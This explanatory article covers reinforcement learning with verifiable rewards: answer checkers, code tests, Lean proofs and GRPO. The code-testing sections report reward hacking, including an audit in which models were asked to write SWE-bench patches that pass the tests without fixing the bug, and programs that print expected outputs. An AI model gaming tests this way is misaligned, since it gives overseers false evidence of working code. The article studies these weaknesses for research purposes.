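# Verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning for language models, and the "golden era" of automatically graded reasoning tests

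## What is a verifiable reward?

A verifiable reward is a number that a computer program gives to a language model's output after checking whether the output is correct. A training algorithm then uses that number to change the model. The check can be very simple, such as extracting the final number from a solution to a maths problem and comparing it with an answer key. The checking program is called the verifier, and training on its scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. From late 2024, RLVR drove fast gains in mathematics and programming. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that it now underpins most open reasoning models, meaning models with published weights that write out long working before they answer. They attribute its appeal partly to cost, since a program can grade outputs cheaply without human annotators,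 and partly to a widespread assumption that a program is hard to game.

### From predicting text to earning a reward

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, an algorithm runs through a very large body of writing and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model continues text plausibly, but that is often not what a user needs. Given a maths question, it may produce another question or a wrong answer, as a web page might. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) criticised the models of the time because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions.

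Developers can fix part of the problem by giving the model good answers to imitate, but reinforcement learning doesn't need such answers. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Given a problem, the policy produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt from first token to last. Something outside the policy scores the rollout, and that score is the reward. An update then changes the parameters to make rollouts like the high-reward ones more probable, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy. (GRPO, a widely used algorithm, makes this update by comparing several rollouts on the same problem.) Imitation training usually makes one or two passes over its data, whereas this cycle can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, according to Lambert in *Reasoning and Inference-Time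 Scaling*.

The reward is usually a single number given at the end of a solution. Even when the solution is several hundred tokens long, the number doesn't indicate which tokens were responsible for it, so its source matters a great deal.

### A reward learned from people

For most requests no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a user asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, grading the reply means judging whether it is clear and complete. The older solution is to learn a reward from human judgements. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered some 65,000 comparisons in which a person looked at two summaries of a Reddit post and picked the better one. They then trained a second language model, the reward model, to output a number r for any summary, fitted so that

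probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean an even chance. With r in hand, reinforcement learning could train a policy to write summaries that score well, and it worked: people preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for an imitation-trained model ten times the size. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same recipe to instructions in general.

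A reward model estimates people's preferences from a limited number of comparisons, and a policy trained to keep raising its score eventually produces text for which the estimate is wrong. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarization policies for increasingly high scores from an early reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-trained policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of unrelated posts, including one about a broken fridge, also contained the misspelling "postponees" and ended with "pls halp".

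Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which raising the proxy reward, the one actually paid, lowers the true reward, the one that a perfect judge would pay. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured its shape. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts. Then they optimised policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. Under reinforcement learning the true score followed

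R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score climbs at first, peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and declines from there, while the proxy score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more comparison data improved the true score. A penalty on drift, which most training recipes include, had roughly the effect of stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

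### A reward computed by a program

In arithmetic, a few lines of code can replace the reward model. Lambert's example is a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The policy lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, adds them one at a time, and puts 77 inside a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting that makes the answer easy to find. The verifier extracts the contents of the box, compares them with the stored answer, 77, and returns a reward of 1. A rollout that counts 1 as a prime arrives at 78 and gets 0. But if it also makes an addition error that lowers the total by one, it ends at 77 and gets 1, because the verifier checks only what is in the box.

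His coding example asks for a Python function, fib(n), that returns the nth Fibonacci number, with fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1. The verifier runs the policy's code on three inputs and checks that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 if any fails, although some setups give partial reward in proportion to the number of tests passed. A function that starts the sequence at 1 fails the first test. A recursive solution and a loop both get 1, however different their code, because the tests depend only on what the function returns. A function that returned 55 for every n above 1 would also get 1, so the choice of tests matters a good deal.

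The formula is short. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, write the reward for output y on prompt x as

v(x, y) = α if y is correct, and 0 otherwise,

with α set to 10 after a few pilot runs. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the over-optimisation curve.) The policy maximises the average of v minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Training on human preferences has the same objective with r in place of v.

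Verifiers come in three main kinds. Answer comparison extracts a final answer and tests whether it equals a stored one. Code execution runs the policy's program on test inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Formal proof checking passes a proof written in a language such as Lean to a small trusted program called the kernel. As *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains, the kernel checks every detail of the argument, including those a human reader would accept without checking. Some researchers also use the word "verifier" for a language model that compares an answer with a reference, but such a judge is itself a learned model and has the same weaknesses as other learned models.

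A reward computed by a program can still be over-optimised. Lambert calls models robust to over-optimisation in mathematics and code, but the *Tülu 3* experiments give a more mixed picture. When Lambert and colleagues loosened the penalty and let the policy drift further from its starting point, the average score over all their evaluations usually fell. Some of that drop was probably due to damage to skills the reward didn't measure, rather than the reward being wrong. But they also found over-optimisation on prompts where the reward checked whether the output obeyed an instruction. Gupta and Joshi write that "a verifier is not an oracle", and checkers of every kind make measurable errors. Even so, the *Tülu 3* team got noisier and mostly worse results when they added a reward model's score to the verifier's than when they used the verifier alone.

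### Checking the answer or checking the steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward scores each step along the way. The rollout that reached 77 through two mistakes that cancelled out earned full marks because the verifier gave an outcome reward.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. Final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5 percent for models trained only on whether the answer was right and 22.3 percent for models trained to imitate human solutions. But among solutions with a correct final answer, human annotators found a faulty step in 12.4 percent of those from the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on answers, compared with 3.8 percent for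 the best process-based method. These figures are rough, since the 12.4 percent falls to 2.1 if both annotators have to agree that a step is wrong and rises to 22.8 if one is enough.

A program can check a final answer against an answer key, but for years no program could reliably judge a step of mathematics written in ordinary prose, so process rewards, which grade each step, depended on human labour. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps and trained a process reward model on them. When the model was used to pick the best of many candidate solutions, its choices were correct on 78.2 percent of 500 problems from MATH, a set of difficult competition problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics and science it reached 72.9 percent, against 63.8 for a reward model trained on outcomes. The large-scale comparison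 was not quite fair, since the two reward models had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller controlled experiment.

Lightman and colleagues, though, used their reward model only to select among finished solutions. Training a policy against it is riskier. Because a process reward model is itself learned, *VeriGate* (2026) warns, a policy trained directly on the model's scores can exploit its systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise objects that scoring steps with a learned model lets a policy game the step scores, a problem RLVR had removed for answers.

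A process reward can also be verifiable if the policy writes its steps in a language that a program can check, such as a formal proof language. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), Lean marks which steps of a failed proof are sound and where the first error occurs. Training on these marks beat training on the final verdict alone in most settings. Most RLVR, however, has the model write in ordinary prose and rewards the outcome.

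### The method before its name

In this line of work, "verifier" originally meant a learned model that predicted whether a solution was right. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems, and a method for choosing among solutions. A model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, these were marked right or wrong using the answer key, and a second model, the verifier, was trained to predict the marks. On a new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be right. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But accuracy started to drop beyond 400 candidates per problem, apparently because a wider search turned up more wrong solutions with high scores, which is a familiar weakness of learned judges.

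That system used the answer key to train the judge, whereas *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to train the model that does the reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question, a program keeps the attempts whose answer matches the key, the model trains on those, and the loop repeats. This is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, because the standard update formula multiplies each attempt's contribution by its reward, so wrong attempts contribute nothing, as if they had been filtered out. Trained this way, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5 percent on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 73.0 percent for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. The loop stalled on problems the model never solved, because they produced no training signal, so Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the answers to those problems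 and asked for reasoning that led to them.

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to write programs using four rewards: −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed a test and +1.0 for one that passed every test. The model set a record on APPS, a collection of hard programming problems, by solving a little over 2 percent of them at the first attempt. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that a system including AlphaProof, which trains itself to prove statements in the formal language Lean, had scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the level of a silver medal. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) later published the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

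The name RLVR dates from *Tülu 3* in November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent model of this type. Lambert recalls that the team had planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. That name did not fit code or instructions, which have no single true answer and are graded by a check that many different outputs can pass. The team presented the method as a simplification of earlier work such as *STaR*. Their contribution was to use it as one stage in training a general-purpose model, with about 30,000 prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program could check. In the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, this stage raised the MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3 percent.

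For the MATH problems, Lambert and colleagues reused the routine that extracted and graded answers in their MATH evaluation, and based the reward on its result. The training problems were different from the test problems, but the grading was the same. When the same check serves as both training reward and test score, the policy learns to produce whatever the check accepts, and the published result measures progress by the same standard.

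## How does a program check an answer, and how often is it wrong?

Whether an answer is accepted depends on details of the checking program that published results rarely describe. To grade a maths problem, the program must find the answer in pages of working, put it in a standard format and determine whether it equals the stored answer. Any of these steps can go wrong. Tests for code and checkers for formal proofs have other weak points.

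### Comparing an answer with a key

In some pipelines, the box around the final answer is one of several strict format rules. According to *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, a response must contain exactly one pair of tags around its working, and a mathematical answer must be in a box. A response that breaks either rule gets 0 and is not graded further. One that follows both gets 0.1 before its answer is checked. The Nvidia pipeline in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) gives no reward for format. It checks only the box that comes after the end of the working, and gives 1 if the answer inside is correct and 0 otherwise.

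A looser search is risky because a long solution contains many numbers. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built a deliberately sloppy checker that took the first number in the response. It accepted about 100 of 120 wrong responses designed to expose such bugs. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut that to 28, and a tighter rule for comparing numbers cut it to zero. Extraction also affects published scores. Gupta and Joshi, citing *Tülu 3*, put its effect on MATH results at up to 10 points.

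Next the program normalises the answer, which means removing differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as extra spaces or typesetting commands. Then it tests for equivalence. Suppose the key contains "1/2" and the model's box contains "0.5". There are three common ways to compare them:

- String comparison rejects the answer, because the characters differ.
- Numeric comparison turns both into decimals and accepts the answer if the gap is smaller than a set tolerance.
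- Symbolic comparison hands both to an algebra program such as SymPy, which can subtract one from the other and simplify. If the result is zero, the two are equal. This also works for expressions with variables, such as x(x + 1) and x² + x.

Many checkers try several methods in order, starting with the one that takes the least computation. One checker audited in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) starts with an exact string match, then compares numbers with a tolerance of 0.01 percent, and uses algebra last. The result can also depend on which version of a software library is installed. *AceReason-Nemotron* names the exact versions of SymPy and the parser used, and calls that configuration crucial.

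### Correct answers that checkers reject

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong output that it accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Their rates are

false positive rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs,

false negative rate = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs.

The share of correct answers that a checker rejects, its false negative rate, is easy to confuse with the share of its rejections that are mistakes. If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a checker rejects all 200 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, its false negative rate is 12.5 percent (100 of 800), but a third of its rejections are mistakes (100 of 300).

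The best-known figure in this area comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and measures the share of a checker's rejections that were wrong. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and a widely used rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of its boxed answers. Two language models re-examined these rejected answers, and both judged the answer correct in 87,000 cases, or 38.5 percent. The paper's abstract describes this as a share of all the model's responses, but it is a share of the rejections, so it is not the false negative rate. The two models' judgments seem reliable, since Xu and colleagues read 200 of the answers that both had judged correct and found one mistake, though that check could not reveal correct answers that the models had missed. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the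 answer key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful measurements of false negative rates in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected answers from several models, had GPT-4o label each one against the answer key, and confirmed on 1,000 examples that its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels. The table gives false negative rates for three popular checkers on answers from one strong reasoning model.

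| Checker | MATH | Skywork-OR1 (harder maths) | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly string matching) | 8% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math (parses formulas) | 5% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify (parses formulas) | 5% | 12% | 53% |

When these checkers accepted an answer, it was correct at least 98 percent of the time. Their typical failure was to reject a correct answer written differently from the key, such as 45° instead of π/4 for an angle, or n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 instead of the notation for choosing 4 things from n. Such failures were more common with answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solve harder problems with more complicated answers. Cai and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, found a similar pattern on 500 MATH problems, where a rule-based checker produced 10.4 percent false negatives and no false positives.

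Xin tested the checkers without any model. She took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection was therefore certain to be an error, and no judge was needed. Four configurations of common checkers, each scored only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent. The two lowest scores came from different settings of the same library, Math-Verify, which gave different verdicts on about half the pairs of original and rewritten answers. The simplest program, a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, scored highest, although it rejected a quarter of the rewrites between fractions and decimals.

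That range is wide partly because of what Xin chose to test. About half of the rewrites changed only spaces and punctuation, and these caused 93 percent of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting. By her counts, that setting accepted about 97 percent of the other rewrites, which is close to its performance on real MATH answers in the table. The reference answers also included 2,000 synthetic ones, and without them the range narrows to between 57.5 and 88.3 percent. The audit is therefore better evidence of what makes checkers fail than of how often they fail in use. Still, a checker that rejects an answer because of a trailing full stop is much easier to fix than one that can't parse difficult formulas, the problem earlier work had blamed.

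Some apparent rejections are crashes. The checker that ends with algebra returned no verdict on 12.7 percent of the rewrites but accepted all the others. It also had the audit's most striking false positive. Its numeric tolerance is relative, so the permitted gap grows with the answer. When the key is 10,000, a response of 10,001 is off by exactly 0.01 percent and passes. Xin found that the checker accepted none of the off-by-one answers below 10,000 and every one it judged from 10,000 upwards.

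Checking programs make many more mistakes when the answer is not a number or formula. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 1,000 questions with one correct and one incorrect response, labelled by at least two people. The checking program Math-Verify judged 83.6 percent of responses correctly when the answer was a number and 72 percent when it was an expression, but only 19.4 percent for multiple choice and 8.6 percent for free text. A program that rejected every response would score 50 percent on this set, so to score below that on multiple choice and free text, Math-Verify must have accepted many incorrect responses or failed to return a usable verdict.

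Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong reward if the answer key is wrong. Gupta and Joshi gather several estimates of how often that happens: 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 62 percent of a sample of tasks that ask for database queries. Human labels on reasoning steps can also be wrong, including about 20 percent of those in PRM800K, the large collection used in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by one estimate.

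### Running a program against tests

A verifier for code runs the model's program on the test inputs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage. In the *AceReason-Nemotron* pipeline, a program earns a reward only if it passes every test within a time limit. Checking 1,024 programs took about nine minutes with 64 parallel processes. Running tests takes far longer than comparing two formulas, so the pipeline trains on mathematics and code separately.

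The time limit is needed because a program may never stop. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) usually allows 10 seconds per test. The pipeline in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the task is to make an existing C++ program faster, instead stops any rewrite that takes more than three times as long as the original. It checks correctness before it measures speed, so a fast program that fails even one test gets no reward.

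A code checker should hide most of its tests from the model, because a model that has seen the tests can write a program that just returns the expected outputs. Ray's deliberately weak code checker ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that just printed the expected text. It accepted all 16 wrong programs in a small set modelled on HumanEval. A stricter version with hidden tests rejected all 16 and still accepted the four correct programs.

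Hidden tests can also be too few to catch wrong programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) demonstrated this early on with EvalPlus, software that automatically generated new inputs for HumanEval. The larger test suite exposed many wrong programs that had passed the original. Gupta and Joshi report that the suite grew 80-fold and that models' measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9 percent.

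But a correct program can also fail a new test. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks with about three tests each, alongside an extended version with about 105. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from a small coding model. Of those that passed the original tests, 15.3 percent failed the extended ones, and the failures were concentrated in a minority of tasks. Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests and earned a reward in a training experiment but failed the extended tests, and could confirm an error in only 47.6 percent of them. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 36 to 61 percent, because the programs cluster in a few tasks. Most of the other programs failed for reasons that were not the model's fault, for example because an extra test rejected correct code or used inputs that the task had ruled out.

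A wrong program can pass the tests more easily on larger software tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each one, a model has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code) that makes the project's tests pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches for 49 of these tasks that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. By Rajan's corrected count, it succeeded on 11 tasks, or 22.4 percent. The first version of the study reported 14 tasks, or 28.6 percent, which appears as 28.5 in Gupta and Joshi's survey. On three of those 14, the only patches that passed were the real fix, which the model had been shown in part and told to avoid.

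The corrected number depends heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, succeeded on an average of 57.8 percent of the same tasks over three runs, or 32 percent when it could not see any of the real fix. Some of the patches are blatant exploits, such as one that passes a task about the memoryview data type by returning the word "memoryview". Others differ from the real fix only on inputs that the bug report doesn't mention, and those may be legitimate alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs from the report lowers the rates to 8.2 percent for the older attacker and 21.8 percent for the newer one.

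These figures count tasks whose tests can be fooled deliberately. Rajan also measured how often ordinary wrong patches pass, using successful attempts that had served as training data for an open coding model. He ran 873 patches that differed from the real fix, and 19.4 percent gave a different result from it on a case the bug report described. A language model reviewed these cases and judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes, while other reviews put the share between 6.4 and 10.5 percent. Among 1,344 passing patches from the leaderboard of another benchmark, DeepSWE, a stricter review confirmed that 12, or 0.9 percent, were wrong. No person labelled any of these cases, and Rajan treats the leaderboard count as a lower bound. Even so, the tests clearly look worse under deliberate attack than they do on ordinary submissions.

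### What a proof checker certifies

Lean's kernel checks the proof itself rather than a handful of test inputs. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. But most problems are first written in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into formal statements. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that the kernel has no access to the original problem. A valid proof of a badly translated statement therefore passes, even though it doesn't prove what the problem asked for.

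Small errors in translating a problem into Lean can make the formal statement false or trivial to prove. If a problem is about positive integers and the translator writes "natural number", the Lean version also covers 0, where the claim may be false. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also returns 0. One problem in the CombiBench benchmark involved the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The translation required that no smaller number be a period, but under Lean's definition 0 is a period of every sequence. No sequence could satisfy that assumption, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the "theorem" had a one-line proof.

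Sometimes the original problem is already wrong. A problem in ProverBench states that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The values x = 1 and y = 4 solve the equation and give u = 2, but 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct formula swaps x and u, so a faithful translation of the printed version cannot be proved.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 statements in total, and got 4,833 warnings. This count is not an error rate, because many of the versions are copies of one another, one statement can trigger several warnings, and warnings are often harmless. Of these warnings, 398 are backed by a machine-checked demonstration that something is wrong, and more than half of those come from ProverBench.

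Faulty statements can push scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two AI provers had solved none of them before; afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. A well-known case is the Lean version of Problem 124 from the collection of open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved this version on its own, but it was easier than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

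The software around the kernel can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let a search command called "apply?" report success even though no proof had gone through the usual kernel check. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and the community has released a stricter checking tool that limits which axioms and commands a proof may use.

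### Why errors run in different directions

An answer checker accepts a response only if it can establish that it matches a single stored answer. A correct answer can take many forms, including some the programmer didn't foresee, while a wrong answer rarely matches the stored one, so most of the checker's errors are rejections of correct answers. A test suite accepts any program that no test catches, so a suite of only three tests can let many faulty programs through. With Lean, the type of error depends on how the problem was translated into a formal statement. A statement that is too weak allows proofs that don't solve the original problem, and a false statement can't be proved, so every attempt is rejected.

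These are tendencies, and a checker's author can reverse them. Gupta and Joshi argue that whether a checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its type. The answer checker that takes 10,001 for 10,000 accepts a wrong answer, while tests can reject correct work, especially if they are faulty or demand something the task never asked for. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches he had found, and 61.9 percent of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the real fix. Their faults included a wrong import path and an assertion that contradicted the documentation. Human-built benchmarks have the same problem. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions.

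Stricter checkers can usually parse fewer kinds of answer. When Ray gave Math-Verify 60 wrong responses, it accepted ten, all of which contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer. A stricter checker built on SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses in the full set, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. Some developers instead use a language model to compare answers. Such a judge can recognise that "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" are the same, an example from *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different benchmark from the one by Yan and colleagues). However, these judges tend to accept too many wrong answers.

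## How does a pass or a fail change the model?

After a verifier marks a rollout right or wrong, a training algorithm uses that mark to adjust the model's billions of parameters. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced to train a maths model with 7 billion parameters. The rewards in that work came from a learned reward model, whereas in RLVR they come from a verifier.

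### The training loop

One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of problems and freeze a copy of the current policy, the "old policy".
2. Sample a group of G rollouts from the old policy for each problem.
3. Run the verifier on every rollout to get its reward, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. Compute each rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than the average for its group.
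5. Adjust the parameters so that every token in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage becomes less probable. A rule called clipping limits the change.
6. Go back to step 1 with the updated policy.

The number of rollouts, their maximum length, and the number of updates per batch vary a lot. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per question, capped each at 1,024 tokens, and made one update per batch. A year later, in *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 rollouts for each of 512 problems, capped each at 20,480 tokens, and split the 8,192 results into 16 successive updates.

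Step 5 changes the policy's scores. At each position, the policy gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose it gave "add" a probability of 0.6, "multiply" 0.3 and "divide" 0.1, and picked "add" in a rollout that passed. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) derives that the update raises the score of "add" in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.3 and 0.1. If the rollout had failed, the update would lower the score of "add" and raise the other two in the same proportions. When the policy picks a token that had a probability of 0.99, that token's score changes in proportion to only 0.01, so most of the change happens at positions where the policy could easily have picked a different token.

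Going back to step 1 matters because the policy trains on its own output, and old output no longer reflects what the current policy would write. Shao and colleagues compared two versions of a simpler method that trains only on correct rollouts. One version used rollouts from the starting model, and the other used rollouts from the current model. The two did about equally well at first, but the second did clearly better later, when the model had diverged from the starting model. GRPO did better than both.

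### From rewards to advantages

Before GRPO, the standard algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect from any point in a text, and the advantage depends on how the actual reward compares with that prediction. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. Shao and colleagues point out that it is also hard to train, because it must predict the reward at every token when only the last token normally receives one.

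GRPO drops the value model and uses the other rollouts on the same problem as the yardstick. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

In a group of 8 rollouts with 2 correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct rollout is 0.75 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73. A wrong rollout is 0.25 below the mean, so its advantage is −0.58. The other rows of this table are calculated the same way.

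| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success therefore gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. They don't depend on the size of the reward, so the table would be the same with the rewards used by Yu and colleagues, who give −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer. If all 8 rollouts pass or all 8 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

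It would be easy to conclude from the +2.65 that a problem with one success in eight changes the model most, but it doesn't. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with pass-or-fail rewards the update from one problem is

standard deviation × (average direction of the correct rollouts − average direction of the wrong ones),

where a rollout's "direction" is the change in parameters that would make it more probable. (The result leaves out clipping, the drift penalty and differences in length.) So the third column of the table also gives the strength of the whole update, apart from how much the correct and wrong rollouts differ, and an even split has the most effect. A single success gets a large advantage, but there is only one of it.

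Bay and Yearick also calculated how much small groups weaken the average update, using a simplified model where each problem has a single adjustable parameter. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, the average update with groups of 8 is 93 percent as large as it would be with very large groups. If the policy solves the problem 5 percent of the time, the figure drops to 54 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take groups of 69 rollouts.

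### The formula, term by term

GRPO changes the parameters θ to increase this objective:

J(θ) = average of (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βDᵢₜ }

The average runs over problems and the groups sampled for them. The first sum runs over the G rollouts in a group and the second over the tokens of each rollout. Dividing by |oᵢ|, the number of tokens in rollout i, makes each rollout count equally, however long it is.

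ρᵢₜ is the probability that the current policy gives to token t of rollout i, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. It equals 1 at the start of a round. If Aᵢ is positive, raising ρᵢₜ increases the objective, and if Aᵢ is negative, lowering it does.

The "clip" function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token from a correct rollout stops contributing to the update once its probability has grown by 20 percent, and a token from a wrong rollout stops once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. At that point the token's gradient is zero, as *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) notes. The "min" makes the rule one-sided, so if the probability of a token from a correct rollout has dropped by 30 percent, the objective still pushes it back up. Updates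 driven by other tokens can still carry a ratio past the limit. Clipping matters only when one batch is used for several updates. Shao and colleagues made a single update per batch, so every ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect.

The last term, βDᵢₜ, is the penalty for drift. D estimates the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. Let x be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current policy's. Then

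D = x − log x − 1.

D is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. If the policy has doubled a token's probability, x is 0.5 and D is about 0.19. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04, so the penalty for that token is less than 0.01, compared with advantages of around 1. This penalty is small, but it applies to every token and grows as the two probabilities diverge.

### One verdict for thousands of tokens

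GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, Aᵢ, even if the rollout is 10,000 tokens long. Deciding which parts of an attempt deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment, and GRPO does very little of it. If the rollout that reached 77 through two errors that cancelled out were one of two passes in a group of eight, every token in it would get an advantage of +1.73, including those in the errors. Gupta and Joshi observe that such a rollout is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but a true positive if the designer wants only the right answer.

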